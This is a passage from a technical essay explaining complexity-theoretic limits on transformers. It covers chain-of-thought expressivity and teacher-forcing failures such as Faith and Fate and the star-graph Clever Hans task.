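If only one of the statements is true, the list makes a move and then reverses it, so the cups end where they started. If both are true, the moves don't cancel, because their order matters. The cup in slot 1 goes to slot 3, the one in 3 goes to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 4 and 4 to 1. So the cups end up moved exactly when "x and y" is true. The combined move is again a single loop through all five slots, like P and Q, so it can be used in a longer list that computes a longer formula. Each level of nesting makes the list about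 four times as long, so its length stays polynomial when the number of levels is logarithmic. The method fails with four or fewer objects, because all the moves cancel after a few levels of nesting. Li and colleagues point out that any rearrangement is a series of swaps, so allowing only swaps makes the puzzle no easier.

If a transformer with a fixed number of layers and log-precision numbers could track the cups through lists of every length in a single pass, Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem would put the puzzle in TC⁰. Barrington's theorem would then put everything else in NC¹ there too, making the two classes equal. So no such transformer exists unless TC⁰ equals NC¹.

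Almost everyone in the field believes the second possibility, but nobody has proved it. Theorists haven't even shown that any polynomial-time problem lies outside TC⁰. Experiments also support the second possibility. Merrill and colleagues found that transformers and state-space models with a fixed number of layers didn't learn to compose the permutations, whereas a recurrent network learned to do so with one layer. But the transformers also had trouble with easier tracking tasks that the theorem doesn't cover, so the theorem can't fully explain what happens in training.

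### Looking up Helen

A complexity class doesn't specify how large a network must be. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) derives an explicit bound by considering only a single layer. In its example, the prompt lists everyone's mother, then everyone's profession, and finally asks for the profession of John's mother. The layer has to find the answer at the position of the token "John". This task is function composition, f(g(x)), where x is John, g maps a person to their mother and f maps a person to their profession.

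The proof imagines three people. Grace knows the mothers, Faye knows the professions, and Xavier needs the answer about John. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier a message, but they can't talk to each other. Even if Grace tells Xavier that the mother is Helen and those bits aren't counted, he still needs Helen's profession from Faye. Faye has to write her message without knowing that Helen matters, so she has to describe her entire list. With n people and n possible professions, that takes n·log n bits.

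A single attention layer puts its tokens in the same position. The new vector at "John" is a weighted average over the whole prompt, and the part of that average that comes from the list of professions plays the role of Faye's message. Each of the H heads contributes a vector of d numbers and one total weight. If each number has p bits, the message has H(d + 1)p bits. The layer must therefore get some questions wrong whenever

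H(d + 1)p < n·log n

For a layer with eight heads, 64 numbers per head and 32 bits per number, the left side is 16,640 bits, so the bound starts to apply at about 1,570 people. The theorem also gives a minimum error rate. If R is the number of missing bits, the layer gives wrong answers for at least a fraction R/(3n·log n) of random lists and questions, or 29% for 10,000 people. Peng and colleagues suspect that real layers do worse, because the proof lets Faye use any code, while a layer can only send weighted averages.

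A two-layer model can fetch "Helen" in the first layer and look up what she does in the second. The theorem shows precisely why lookups that depend on each other need separate layers, but it doesn't limit a model with dozens of layers, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge.

For deeper networks, the paper relies on a conjecture about memory. A computer can simulate a transformer with any fixed number of layers using working memory proportional to only the logarithm of the prompt's length, if it recomputes earlier results whenever it needs them. Many problems seem to need more memory than that. One is deciding whether a chain of permitted steps leads from given premises to a conclusion, which is close to what people usually mean by reasoning. If the conjecture L ≠ NL is true (roughly, that a machine with logarithmic memory could solve more problems if it could always guess correctly), then no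 transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve this problem in one pass for prompts of every length. The difficulty arises only for chains with more steps than roughly the logarithm of the prompt's length, and the paper calls such results "mere warnings".

Peng and colleagues also suggest that these limits explain much of why language models fail at tasks such as multiplying long numbers. The theorem does not explain failures at multiplication, because multiplying two numbers is in TC⁰, as the results that Merrill and colleagues cite imply. A model that multiplies badly may have too few layers or may not have learned the method, but neither the TC⁰ bound nor the memory conjecture rules out multiplication.

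### A proof without conjectures

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves a limit for Transformers with several layers without relying on any unproved assumption. The task is to evaluate a chain of L functions, each of which takes the previous result as part of its input. The prompt lists the functions in reverse order, so the last one to be applied comes first. The mask blocks attention to later positions, so the model processes the final function's description without access to the information that determines which of its values will matter.

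The proof turns the network into another game of messages, with one round per layer. After each round, it keeps track of a large set of possible functions for the early part of the prompt, all of which would have led to the same messages so far. If that set is still large enough after L rounds, it contains functions that give different answers and that the last token can't tell apart. A transformer with L layers must therefore fail whenever

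Hdp ≤ n^(1/16ᴸ)

With one more layer, a transformer can do the task even if its width grows only as a power of log n. A transformer without the mask needs only about log L layers. Chen and colleagues rely on the mask because a comparable proof for transformers without it would imply a breakthrough in circuit complexity. Hahn faced the same barrier.

No model in use comes near the conditions of the theorem. With two layers and the same heads as before, Hdp is 16,384, and the bound applies only to prompts of at least 16,384²⁵⁶ tokens, a number with about 1,080 digits. For the bound to apply to a prompt of a million tokens, Hdp would have to be at most 1.06, so the network could hardly store one bit. The theorem is valuable because it proves that one extra layer can make an enormous difference.

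Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* draws a larger conclusion, that some compositional problems "will always be beyond" language models built on transformers. The theorem shows only that each network has some problem too large for it, which leaves open whether a larger network could solve that problem. As Peng told the magazine, larger models can solve much harder problems, but the difficulty returns if the problems grow as well.

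### Letting the depth grow

All of these limits on multi-layer networks assume that the number of layers stays fixed as the input grows. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) studies "looped" transformers, which run the same block of middle layers several times, and lets the number of repetitions grow with the logarithm of the input length. A single set of weights can then recognise any regular language, meaning any pattern that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can check. Following the cups is one example, since the machine only has to remember which of the 120 arrangements is current. The same kind of network can also decide whether a path connects two points of a graph.

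To track the cups, the network groups neighbouring moves, as Li and colleagues found some trained networks do. An earlier construction of this kind needed different weights for every input length. Merrill and Sabharwal avoid this by showing that seven layers can divide small whole numbers and find the remainder, which the network uses to route information between positions. They assume an idealised form of attention that spreads its weight evenly over the highest-scoring positions.

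An ordinary transformer can contain the unrolled loop, so the result also applies to networks with a fixed number of layers on inputs up to a certain length. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough for any regular language on strings of up to 107 symbols, and 80 layers for about 440,000, which implies about four more layers for every doubling of the length. For paths in a graph, the limits are 128 points with 32 layers and 2.1 billion with 80. Making the network wider is a poor substitute because, under the usual conjectures, the width would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length. Their experiments suggest that the depth a network needs to learn these tasks also grows with the logarithm of the length.

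To find connections in a sparse graph, a transformer probably needs a number of layers that grows roughly with the logarithm of the graph's size. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) relates transformers to clusters of machines that exchange messages in rounds. Every known method for solving this problem on such clusters appears to need a number of rounds that grows with the same logarithm, and researchers now base other results on the conjecture that every possible method does.

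This considerably weakens LeCun's argument for tasks like the cups. The number of steps is constant for a given network, but a modest increase in that number lets a network handle much longer inputs. Working out the output of an arbitrary logic circuit, however, is among the hardest problems in P, and theorists don't expect depth that grows like the logarithm of the input length, or even like a power of that logarithm, to be enough. If they are right, extra layers would help much less with such problems.

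### Finite lists and human memory

A theorem about inputs of unlimited length doesn't rule out success at any particular length. Hahn points out that for any maximum length N, someone can build a transformer that makes no mistakes on parity or brackets up to N. The proof implies only that its layers, heads or weights must grow with N. Similarly, a laptop can't check brackets nested to every depth because its memory is finite, but this isn't evidence that it can't run a theorem prover.

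The theory also doesn't predict the input size at which models will begin to fail. Peng and colleagues note that the limits Hahn proved apply only to unrealistically large inputs, but that some hard problems become difficult at quite small sizes. Conversely, programs now solve very large instances of certain logic puzzles that are intractable in the worst case. To find out whether a particular model can follow a hundred swaps in one pass, we would have to test it or examine its weights.

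People also have trouble with nested structures. Most readers get lost in the grammatical sentence "The cup the boy the teacher called dropped broke," whose clauses are nested like brackets. It means that the teacher called the boy, the boy dropped the cup, and the cup broke. Hahn cites research on such sentences going back to 1963 and notes a resemblance to transformers. Some theories of human reading hold that we process each word by attending to chunks stored earlier, and they predict this difficulty because such a mechanism can't count brackets.

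The comparison is imperfect because someone who follows the cups in their head can slow down when the list gets hard, whereas a forward pass always ends after its last layer. LeCun is right about that difference. But slowing down helps only while the person can remember where the cups are, and few people could follow a hundred swaps read aloud without losing one. We give them a pencil and paper rather than conclude that they can't reason. A transformer that reads back its own earlier output has the equivalent, and Merrill and Sabharwal state that such a network falls outside their formal model, so the TC⁰ bound doesn't cover it.

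## What writing intermediate steps restores

A six-layer network that writes 500 tokens before answering runs through its layers 500 times, and each pass can use the token the previous pass produced. The longest chain of dependent operations is therefore about 3,000 layers long instead of six. The proof that a single pass is in TC⁰ converts the network into a circuit whose depth doesn't grow with the length of the input. Converting 500 passes this way requires stacking 500 such circuits, because each needs the token produced by the one before it. If the number of written tokens grows with the input, so does the depth of the stack, and the proof no longer gives a TC⁰ bound.

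A result that first appears in the last layer can reach the first layer of the next pass only as a token, and one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits. So written steps help most when the intermediate results are short. The five cups suit the method well because they have only 120 arrangements, which seven bits can distinguish.

### One row at a time

A model that writes out the row after each swap reproduces the table from the worked example, one row at a time. Suppose it has written the first two rows, C B A D E and C B E D A, and the next swap is of slots 2 and 4. Slots 1, 3 and 5 don't change, so for each of them the model copies the token five places back. For slot 2 it copies the cup that was in slot 4 (D), which is three places back. For slot 4 it copies the cup that was in slot 2 (B), which is seven places back.

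The model only has to compute the distance back to the token it needs. Ten possible swaps and five slots give 50 cases, few enough for a small feed-forward network to store as a table. An attention head can then fetch the token at that distance. The same table works for any number of swaps.

To find the next swap, the model must also work out how many rows it has written and look up the matching entry in the list. Only this step gets harder as the list grows, and many of the technical conditions in the theorems concern lookups of this kind.

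### From cups to computers

A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, works in simple steps as its head moves along a tape of symbols. At each step, the machine looks up the symbol under the head and its own internal state in a fixed table, which gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. If a transformer can write one token to record each step, it can run any program.

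Pérez and others proved a version of this in 2019. Their transformer had a separate network for reading the input and an unusual way of encoding positions. It also needed numbers of unlimited precision, as Yu, Gao and Zhang point out in *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (2025). In 2023, Feng and others showed that written steps let a transformer with a fixed number of layers evaluate arithmetic expressions, which it probably can't do in one pass. It can rewrite the expression after every operation, as schoolchildren do: 3 + (2 − 1) × 5 = 3 + 1 × 5 = 3 + 5 = 8.

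Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the power of a transformer depends on the number of steps it writes. Let CoT(t) be the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve by writing t tokens, where t may depend on the input length n. Leaving out logarithmic factors in the second time bound, they proved that

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

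CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n)

The left side of the first line means that t tokens are enough to imitate t steps of a Turing machine. The right side holds because an ordinary computer can imitate the transformer, and most of the computer's time goes to comparing each token with every earlier one. The second line limits the memory the computer needs, since it has to keep only the written tokens and a little working space and can recompute everything else.

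| Tokens written | What the transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰ | Multiplying two numbers |
| About log n | At most what a computer can solve with logarithmic memory | No known problem where this helps |
| About n | Everything a machine with fixed memory can check, and possibly more | Tracking the cups |
| About n² | Also whether one point of a network of one-way links leads to another | Following a chain of premises to a conclusion |
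| Any polynomial in n | Exactly P | Whether a set of simple if-then rules is consistent |

The result in the last row was, to Merrill and Sabharwal's knowledge, the first exact match between a kind of transformer and a standard complexity class, P. It answers LeCun's objection about constant computation if the objection is read as a claim about what is possible in principle. Under the theorem's assumptions, if an ordinary program can solve a yes-or-no problem in polynomial time, so can some transformer with a fixed number of layers that can write intermediate steps. But P includes problems with running times like n¹⁰, and Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model a polynomial number of times is probably impractical.

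In 2024, Li and colleagues (not the Li who studied the shuffling puzzle) proved a similar theorem about circuits. According to Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna's *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025), it shows that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can simulate a circuit of T gates by writing T tokens. The natural way is for each token to record the output of one gate. For "(true or false) and not (false and true)", the model would write true for the first bracket, false for the second, true for its negation and true for the whole. Theorists expect a modest number of extra layers to help little with arbitrary circuits, so writing intermediate steps makes the greatest difference there.

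### Finding the right note

To imitate a Turing machine, the network has to find what it last wrote at the head's current position on the tape. To track this position, it can attend equally to all its moves so far, counting a move to the right as +1 and a move to the left as −1. After i moves, the average is the head's position divided by i. Position 3 therefore gives 3/7 after seven moves and 3/13 after thirteen, so the network can't match visits to the same position by comparing the averages directly.

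Merrill and Sabharwal get around this with layer normalisation, an operation that transformers already contain. It subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and rescales the list to a fixed length. For position x, the network forms the four numbers

(x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i)

Rescaling cancels i, so position 3 gives the same list after seven moves as after thirteen. The dot product of two such lists is 1 if the positions match and less than 1 if they don't, so an attention head can pick out the matches.

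But the margin is tiny. The dot product is 0.997 for positions 3 and 4, but for positions 1,000 and 1,001 it falls short of 1 by only about 5 × 10⁻¹³. Ordinary 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so with them this lookup would begin to confuse neighbouring positions somewhere after position 50. The theorem avoids the problem by giving the network c·log(n + t) bits for each number, so precision grows slowly with the length of the input and the working. Like the work on looped transformers, it also assumes an idealised form of attention that ignores all but the highest-scoring positions. Ordinary attention would treat positions 1,000 and 1,001 almost equally unless the network's weights magnified the difference enormously.

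Merrill and Sabharwal also make two smaller assumptions about the architecture. They assume that a token cannot attend to itself and that the network can apply layer normalisation to a chosen part of a vector instead of the whole. They need these assumptions only to show what transformers can do, and their upper limits hold without them.

The construction needs no special position vectors. If the input begins with a start marker, a head that attends equally to i tokens gives the marker a weight of 1/i, from which the network can work out how many tokens there are. Without a marker or position vectors, a network can't count. Yu and colleagues prove that it must give the same output for three A's as for five, since the average of identical vectors is the same however many there are.

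Context length is a more basic restriction, because every deployed model can read only a limited number of tokens. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini dealt with this in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) by sliding the window. The model reads the oldest symbols of a long string, adds new ones at the end and moves along. This makes it a "Lag system", a type of machine long known to be able to run any program. The researchers found one that needs just 2,027 rules. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro applied all of them correctly, using a single fixed prompt and choosing the most probable token every time. These rules cover every possible case, so the model was a general-purpose computer, provided that something outside it stored the string.

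The model serves as a lookup table with 2,027 entries, and any reasoning is in the program that somebody encodes in the string. Very simple devices can be universal computers, so the result shows less about reasoning than it might seem to. It does rule out the claim that producing one token at a time prevents a system from carrying out a computation.

### How much writing is enough

Writing only a few intermediate tokens hardly helps. Suppose the only tokens are 0 and 1 and the input has about 1,000 symbols. Ten written tokens can then form only 1,024 different chains. A circuit can check all of them in parallel, testing whether every token in a chain is the one the network would have written at that point, and then take the answer from the one chain that passes. This circuit is much wider than one for a single pass but hardly any deeper. The same holds whenever the vocabulary is fixed and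 the number of written tokens grows only logarithmically with input length, because the number of possible chains is then polynomial in that length.

Yehudai and colleagues prove a limit of this kind for problems shaped like a tree, in which some questions depend on the answers to others. One of their examples is finding the US state whose highest mountain is the lowest, which requires finding the highest mountain in every state before comparing them. For a tree of n questions, about log n written tokens are too few unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, but a number proportional to n is enough.

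Writing is also slow. A deep transformer can answer all the questions at one level of the tree in a single layer, so a balanced tree of 1,000 questions needs only about ten layers. A shallow transformer that writes out its steps needs about 1,000 sequential passes, though the same small network can handle larger trees by writing more. The number of tokens needed also depends on how the problem is laid out. In the solution by Feng and others for arithmetic expressions, it grows at least with the square of the expression's length. Yehudai and colleagues use fewer tokens by including each token's place in the tree in its position, so the model doesn't have to work out the structure from brackets.

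Merrill and Sabharwal's time bound also implies that if a problem takes a computer T steps, and T is much larger than n², a transformer has to write at least about √T tokens to solve it. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) gives stronger bounds for three particular problems, which each need a number of tokens proportional to the input length. Since each new token attends to everything before it, the total computation grows at least with the square of the length. These proofs assume that each pass can move only a fixed amount of information from one part of the prompt to another. That is stricter than Merrill and Sabharwal's model, where the amount can grow with log n, so the results may overstate how much real networks must write.

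Existing models don't seem to write more for problems that are harder in the textbook sense. *LLM Complexity* (2026) gave five open-weight models twelve algorithmic tasks on lists of 10 to 100 items. The number of tokens they wrote had little to do with the worst-case running time of the best-known kind of solution. In theory, the two needn't match closely, because written steps supply sequential computation, and running time is a poor measure of how much of that a task requires. Sorting a list takes more operations than following the cups, yet sorting is in TC⁰ and following the cups probably isn't.

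Writing intermediate steps doesn't help with some tasks. Yu and colleagues asked how many weights a transformer with fixed-precision numbers needs to reproduce a list of N questions and answers. In the worst case, the number of weights grows roughly in proportion to N, with or without written steps. They treat reasoning largely as memorising such lists and conclude that written steps don't improve reasoning across the board. But if the answers follow no rule, reproducing them is more like recalling telephone numbers than reasoning, and working on paper doesn't help anyone recall them. Yu and colleagues also note that their theorems don't conflict with the result about P, which concerns problems with a known algorithm.

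### Working that carries over to longer problems

All these theorems show that suitable weights exist. In April 2026, Kraus and colleagues studied a stronger requirement, that a learner which sees only examples up to some length should find a method that also works on much longer ones. Their idealised learner fits every training example perfectly and prefers simple networks. Earlier work had shown that such a learner succeeds on tasks expressible in C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs work largely by counting.

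Kraus and colleagues prove that if C-RASP can generate the chain of thought for a yes-or-no problem, the problem was already in TC⁰. So if we insist on this guarantee, written steps add nothing beyond TC⁰ for transformers with a fixed vocabulary and the usual position encodings. For a problem outside TC⁰, such as following the cups (if the usual conjecture is right), some schedule of increasing test lengths makes the learner fail again and again, however long its training examples become. This doesn't contradict Merrill and Sabharwal's result, because the weights still exist even though the idealised learner can't be relied on to find them from short examples.

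The two obstacles are copying an arbitrary string, during which the network has to keep track of its position, and finding the latest of several entries about the same thing. In a long record of the cups, for example, slot 1 appears many times, and only the last entry counts.

Kraus and colleagues deal with the first obstacle by using the marker tokens from their cups experiment, or "signposts", which the model can repeat in its working whenever it refers to a position. For the second, they have the model record changes instead of values. In the worked example, slot 1 starts with A, changes from A to C at the first swap, and changes from C to A at the fourth. The network can find out what is there now by counting arrivals and departures, without identifying the latest entry. A has arrived twice, counting the start, and left once, while C has arrived once and left once, so A is in the slot.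 This method works equally well for records of any length.

With both devices, the idealised learner can learn to imitate any Turing machine and remain correct on longer inputs. Its working is longer than the machine's own run only by a constant factor, plus some extra length for reading the input. The theorem requires unlimited signposts, which no real vocabulary has, but a model that can read at most N tokens needs only N/2 of them.

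The experiments, though limited, agree with the theory. Networks trained on parity with the usual intermediate steps failed on longer strings, while networks that recorded changes handled strings twice as long as any in training. These results come from the best three of seven training runs, so they show what the formats make possible rather than what a typical run achieves. Seeing changes recorded also helped existing models that wrote no intermediate steps. Kraus and colleagues gave three of these models short programs and asked for the final values of some variables. All three did much better when comments in the program gave each variable's old and new value.

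The changes in a puzzle about cups are easy to list. Kraus and colleagues admit that the equivalent may be hard to identify for a legal argument or a medical diagnosis, where nobody knows what the corresponding Turing machine looks like. They also leave open how ordinary training could achieve this reliably.

### Text that is hard to write from left to right

A broader impossibility claim applies to every kind of next-token model, with any number of layers. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, start from the fact that a standard model does only a polynomial amount of computation for each next-token probability. That isn't enough for some collections of text, because the right probabilities depend on which complete solutions exist, as they did in the half-filled crossword.

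*Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) notes that even approximating the probabilities is NP-hard for some of the collections that Lin and colleagues describe. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. More training doesn't help unless the model's number of parameters grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the text.

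Even with a polynomial number of written intermediate steps, a transformer can't solve problems outside P, so if P ≠ NP, those steps don't remove the limit. The theorem is correct, but it is a poor argument against autoregressive models in particular. One of the alternatives that Lin and colleagues discuss is the energy-based model, which LeCun has promoted since at least 2007. Such a model assigns a score to a complete string, so it can check a finished crossword at once. To produce one, it has to search for a string with a good score, and the difficulty is now in that search rather than in computing the probabilities.

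In some cases, though, the difficulty comes entirely from the order of writing. Consider lines such as "2773 = 47 × 59", but with much larger numbers. They are easy to produce by picking two primes first and multiplying them, but someone who writes each line from left to right has to put down the product and then factor it. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) uses a case like this to show that, assuming factoring large numbers is hard, autoregressive models can fail where an efficient program of another kind succeeds.

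Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) describe exactly which collections of text an efficient program can produce one token at a time when it sees only its earlier output, in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*. Lin and colleagues required the model to compute each probability. Arnon and colleagues require it only to draw tokens with roughly the right frequencies, which is easier, so their limits are stronger. Such a program still cannot produce the factoring example, or any list of pairs in which the first item is easy to compute from the second but the second is hard to compute from the first.

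They also show two ways to avoid this problem. One is to let the program insert tokens anywhere, so it can write the factors first and then put the product in front of them. The other is to let it keep private notes, so it can choose the factors before it starts the line. Their method for doing without k bits of notes makes the program about 2ᵏ times larger, so removing even 20 bits can make it about a million times larger. A chain of thought that isn't part of the final text provides such notes: the model writes 47 and 59 in its working, multiplies them and then prints the line. This works only when the model chooses the number itself. If a user supplies a large number and asks for its factors, no known method of taking notes makes the task easy.

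### A bound on one token

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, claim to prove the much stronger result that a model "will unavoidably hallucinate" if its prompt of N tokens contains a task that takes on the order of n³ steps or more, with n smaller than N. Processing the prompt takes about N²·d operations, where d is the length of the vectors, whatever the prompt says. When they gave a small Llama model a prompt of 17 tokens, it always performed the same 109 billion operations, whether the prompt asked for an explanation of renewable energy or the solution to an equation. Their proof cites the time hierarchy theorem of 1965, according to which a computer can solve more problems when it has a larger time limit.

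The 1965 theorem is sound, but Sikka and Sikka apply it to the wrong quantity. In a forum thread about the paper, the user hwayne objected that it confuses predicting one token with producing a whole answer. By the same logic, a processor that does a fixed amount of work in each clock cycle could never sort a list. The objection is right. The paper itself measured 109 billion operations for 17 tokens, or about 6.4 billion per token, so writing 1,000 tokens adds more than 6 trillion operations. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem directly contradicts the general claim, since every yes-or-no problem that takes n³ steps is in P.

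Some of the paper's examples fail to show a limit even on a single pass. One is multiplying two n-by-n matrices, which takes n³ multiplications by the school method. But a prompt with two 100-by-100 matrices contains 20,000 numbers, so N² is at least 400 million, while the task needs one million multiplications. Another example is listing every string of k symbols from a given set. The list grows exponentially with k, so no machine can print it quickly. Sikka and Sikka extend the claim to counting the strings, but that only requires calculating a power. For two symbols and a length of 20, the answer is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576.

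The paper also argues that one agent can't check another's work, because checking would take as long as solving. As hwayne points out, many problems are hard to solve and easy to check. The paper's own example is better chosen, because confirming that a route through 20 cities is the shortest possible does seem harder than confirming that it visits them all. But the figure of about 10¹⁷ routes assumes that the checker tries every one. A textbook method that reuses partial results needs a few hundred million steps.

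Sikka and Sikka consider models that write out their reasoning. They intuitively don't believe that this overcomes the limit, but leave a rigorous analysis to later work. Their first reason is that each step is still a pass of the same limited kind, which is no obstacle if the steps are small enough. Their second, a serious practical point, is that real models can't write nearly as many tokens as hard problems require. A model that can write a million tokens can't complete a task of a billion dependent steps unless it finds a shorter method or hands the work to an ordinary program. Vishal Sikka accepts the second remedy, according to Futurism's *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*. He told Wired that the limit applies to "a pure LLM" and that developers can overcome it with components built around the model.

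## Whether next-token training teaches reasoning

The theorems about written steps concern weights that a mathematician has chosen for the purpose. Real models get their weights from training, and the usual method is teacher forcing. A program takes a question q and a reference answer with tokens r₁ to rₙ, and adjusts the weights to increase

log p(r₁ | q) + log p(r₂ | q, r₁) + … + log p(rₙ | q, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

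During training, the network predicts each token of the reference answer from the true tokens before it, even where it would have written different ones. It is therefore not trained to continue from its own mistakes, which may make errors compound faster. It may also learn to predict the tokens without learning the method that produced them.

### Long multiplication as a graph

The best-known evidence of this danger comes from Dziri, Lu and colleagues, in *Faith and Fate* (2023). They chose three tasks that they could make larger step by step. One is multiplication, and another is a logic puzzle about which owner and pet belong in which house. In the third, the model picks numbers from a list so that their sum is as large as possible and no two are neighbours. (From 3, 5, 3 the right choice is the two 3s, although 5 is the largest number.)

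They drew a computation graph for each problem, in which every node is an intermediate result, with arrows leading to it from the results it depends on. The graph for 7 × 49 starts with the digits, which lead to 7 × 9 = 63 and 7 × 4 = 28. Adding the 6 carried from 63 to 28 gives 34, and writing the remaining 3 after it gives 343. The longest path through the graph gives the number of steps that must be done in sequence.

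In 2023, Dziri and colleagues found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 got 55% and 59% of three-digit multiplications right, and that accuracy on all three of their tasks fell towards zero as the problems grew. The paper's training experiments are less dated than those scores. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, and it became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had seen but failed on larger ones. The pattern was the same when the training problems included written-out working, and when training continued long after accuracy had levelled off, which cost $50,000 for one run.

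Some digits of a product are easy to get without multiplying. To find them, the paper measures what share of the uncertainty about an output Y disappears once some of the inputs X are known:

(H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

Here H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. The share is 100% for the last digit of a product, given the last digits of the two factors. For example, 347 × 829 must end in 3 because 7 × 9 = 63. The leading digits of the factors are also a good guide to the leading digits of the product. The models learned both patterns, so even their wrong answers often began and ended correctly.

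Dziri and colleagues also looked for memorised fragments. For each node in GPT-3's working, they took the part of the graph that leads up to it and counted how often the same part occurred in the training data. These fragments appeared there far more often for problems that GPT-3 got right than for those it got wrong. They conclude that the model matches pieces of remembered calculations instead of applying a general method. But this is only a correlation, and any learner does better on what it has practised. A child who has learned long multiplication will still make fewer mistakes with 6 × 7 than with 12 × 13. The researchers also had no access to GPT-3's internal vectors, which might have settled the question.

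Their result on products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, a size missing from the model's training, is harder to dismiss. In 82.3% of the cases where the final answer was correct, the working before it contained at least one error, so the written steps can't have fully determined those answers.

Dziri and colleagues also blame autoregression itself, arguing that producing tokens in order makes a model choose each word greedily, without a grasp of the whole problem, and that asking for written steps can't fix this. They support this with a version of the compounding-error formula that includes a small chance of recovery. But they acknowledge that transformers can express all three tasks, and none of their experiments compares an autoregressive model with another kind. The results therefore can't separate the effect of autoregression from that of the training data.

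Later work suggests that the training data matter a great deal. In *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, Malach (2023) trained a small network without attention to multiply four-digit numbers one token at a time. The training examples spelled out every step of long multiplication, padded the numbers to equal length and used a single token for each pair of digits to be multiplied. The network got 96.9% of new problems exactly right, the same as Goat, a fine-tuned transformer with about nine times as many weights. GPT-4 had scored 5.3% on the task.

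Malach's test problems were no longer than the ones in training, so this work doesn't address the finding about larger sizes. The adding task of Sinha and colleagues is better evidence on long calculations, since newer autoregressive models handled very long lists once they could write out their working. Developers train these models partly by rewarding correct final answers.

However, high scores on familiar kinds of problem are still weak evidence that a model has learned a general method. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) cites experiments in which trained models scored perfectly on new examples from the training distribution but at chance on examples from a different one, even though nobody had chosen the second distribution to make them fail.

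### One hard step and many easy ones

Bachmann and Nagarajan describe a task on which teacher forcing fails even when the test problems are exactly like the training problems. The model gets a star-shaped map, in which several arms lead out from a centre, and has to give the route from the centre to the end of one arm. A small map with two arms might look like this, as a shuffled list of links:

1→8, 7→3, 9→4, 5→1, 7→5, 3→9

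The start is 7 and the goal is 8. Working backwards makes this easy, since only 1 leads to 8, only 5 leads to 1, and 7 leads to 5. The answer is 7, 5, 1, 8. Under teacher forcing, the network learns it one token at a time:

1. Given 7, predict 5. Two links leave 7, so the network has to find out which arm contains the goal.
2. Given 7 and 5, predict 1. Only one link leaves 5, and it leads to 1.
3. Given 7, 5 and 1, predict 8. Again there is only one link to look up.

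Predicting each node after the first step takes a single lookup, however long the arms are, and a transformer learns this quickly. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the network has learned the shortcut, it learns nothing more from the later tokens, and only the first step, the 5, still provides information about how to find the right arm.

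A single token provides little training signal here. To predict it properly, the network has to chain several backward lookups, and one wrong lookup gives a wrong node just as four do. Training therefore can't improve the method gradually. If each of four steps could be any of ten operations, the right combination would be one of 10,000. For l steps and a set C of candidate operations, there are |C|ˡ combinations, and Bachmann and Nagarajan prove under certain assumptions that learning from the first token alone takes time exponential in l.

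In their experiments, the researchers trained transformers of two sizes and Mamba, a state-space model, on up to 200,000 maps of the same shape, with different numbers on the nodes each time. All the models learned to reproduce the training answers perfectly, but on new maps with d arms they found the right arm only about one time in d, the rate expected from random guessing. To check the explanation, the researchers supplied a randomly chosen first step. In nearly every case the model then followed that arm to its end, whether or not the goal was there.

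They also changed the training so that the shortcut wouldn't work. In "teacherless" training, meaningless symbols replace the earlier answer tokens in the input, and the network has to predict the whole route from the map alone. On most maps this was too hard for the models to fit even the training data, but on some of the easier ones they learned to solve new maps well. The models got the nodes near the goal right first and then those further back, which suggests that they had found the backward method. Writing the route in reverse order worked better. Even small models trained from scratch could then learn the task with ordinary teacher forcing, because every step, including the first, was a single lookup.

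This failure differs from compounding error because the model goes wrong at the first step, before any errors can compound. Bachmann and Nagarajan add that an external checker can't extract a plan the model never learned. With five arms, a checker could still find the right one by having the model try repeatedly. But if a problem had ten such choices in a row and only the final result could be checked, there would be nearly ten million combinations to try.

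### Is it the shortcut?

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, agrees that standard training fails on this task but disputes the explanation. He confirmed the failure with small transformers, which couldn't learn even nine-node maps from 100 million fresh examples. He then found several minor changes that made the task learnable, nearly all of which kept ordinary next-token prediction.

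One change is to ask for the route to any node on an arm, not always to the node at its end. In the example, if the goal is 5, the first step is the goal itself. Finding the first step takes one backward lookup if the goal is 1 and two if it is 8. The network can learn the short cases and build on them to solve longer ones. The later tokens are as easy as before, so the shortcut is still there, but it no longer prevents learning. Mixing maps with arms of different lengths has a similar effect.

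Frydenlund also hid or replaced some of the true answer tokens during training. When the 5 is missing from the input, the network has to look backward from the 8 to predict the 1, which is part of what it must do to predict the 5. Training on branching trees also helped, even though the test still used plain arms. All these changes let the network practise smaller versions of the hard step. Frydenlund attributes the failure on the original task to the absence of these smaller steps.

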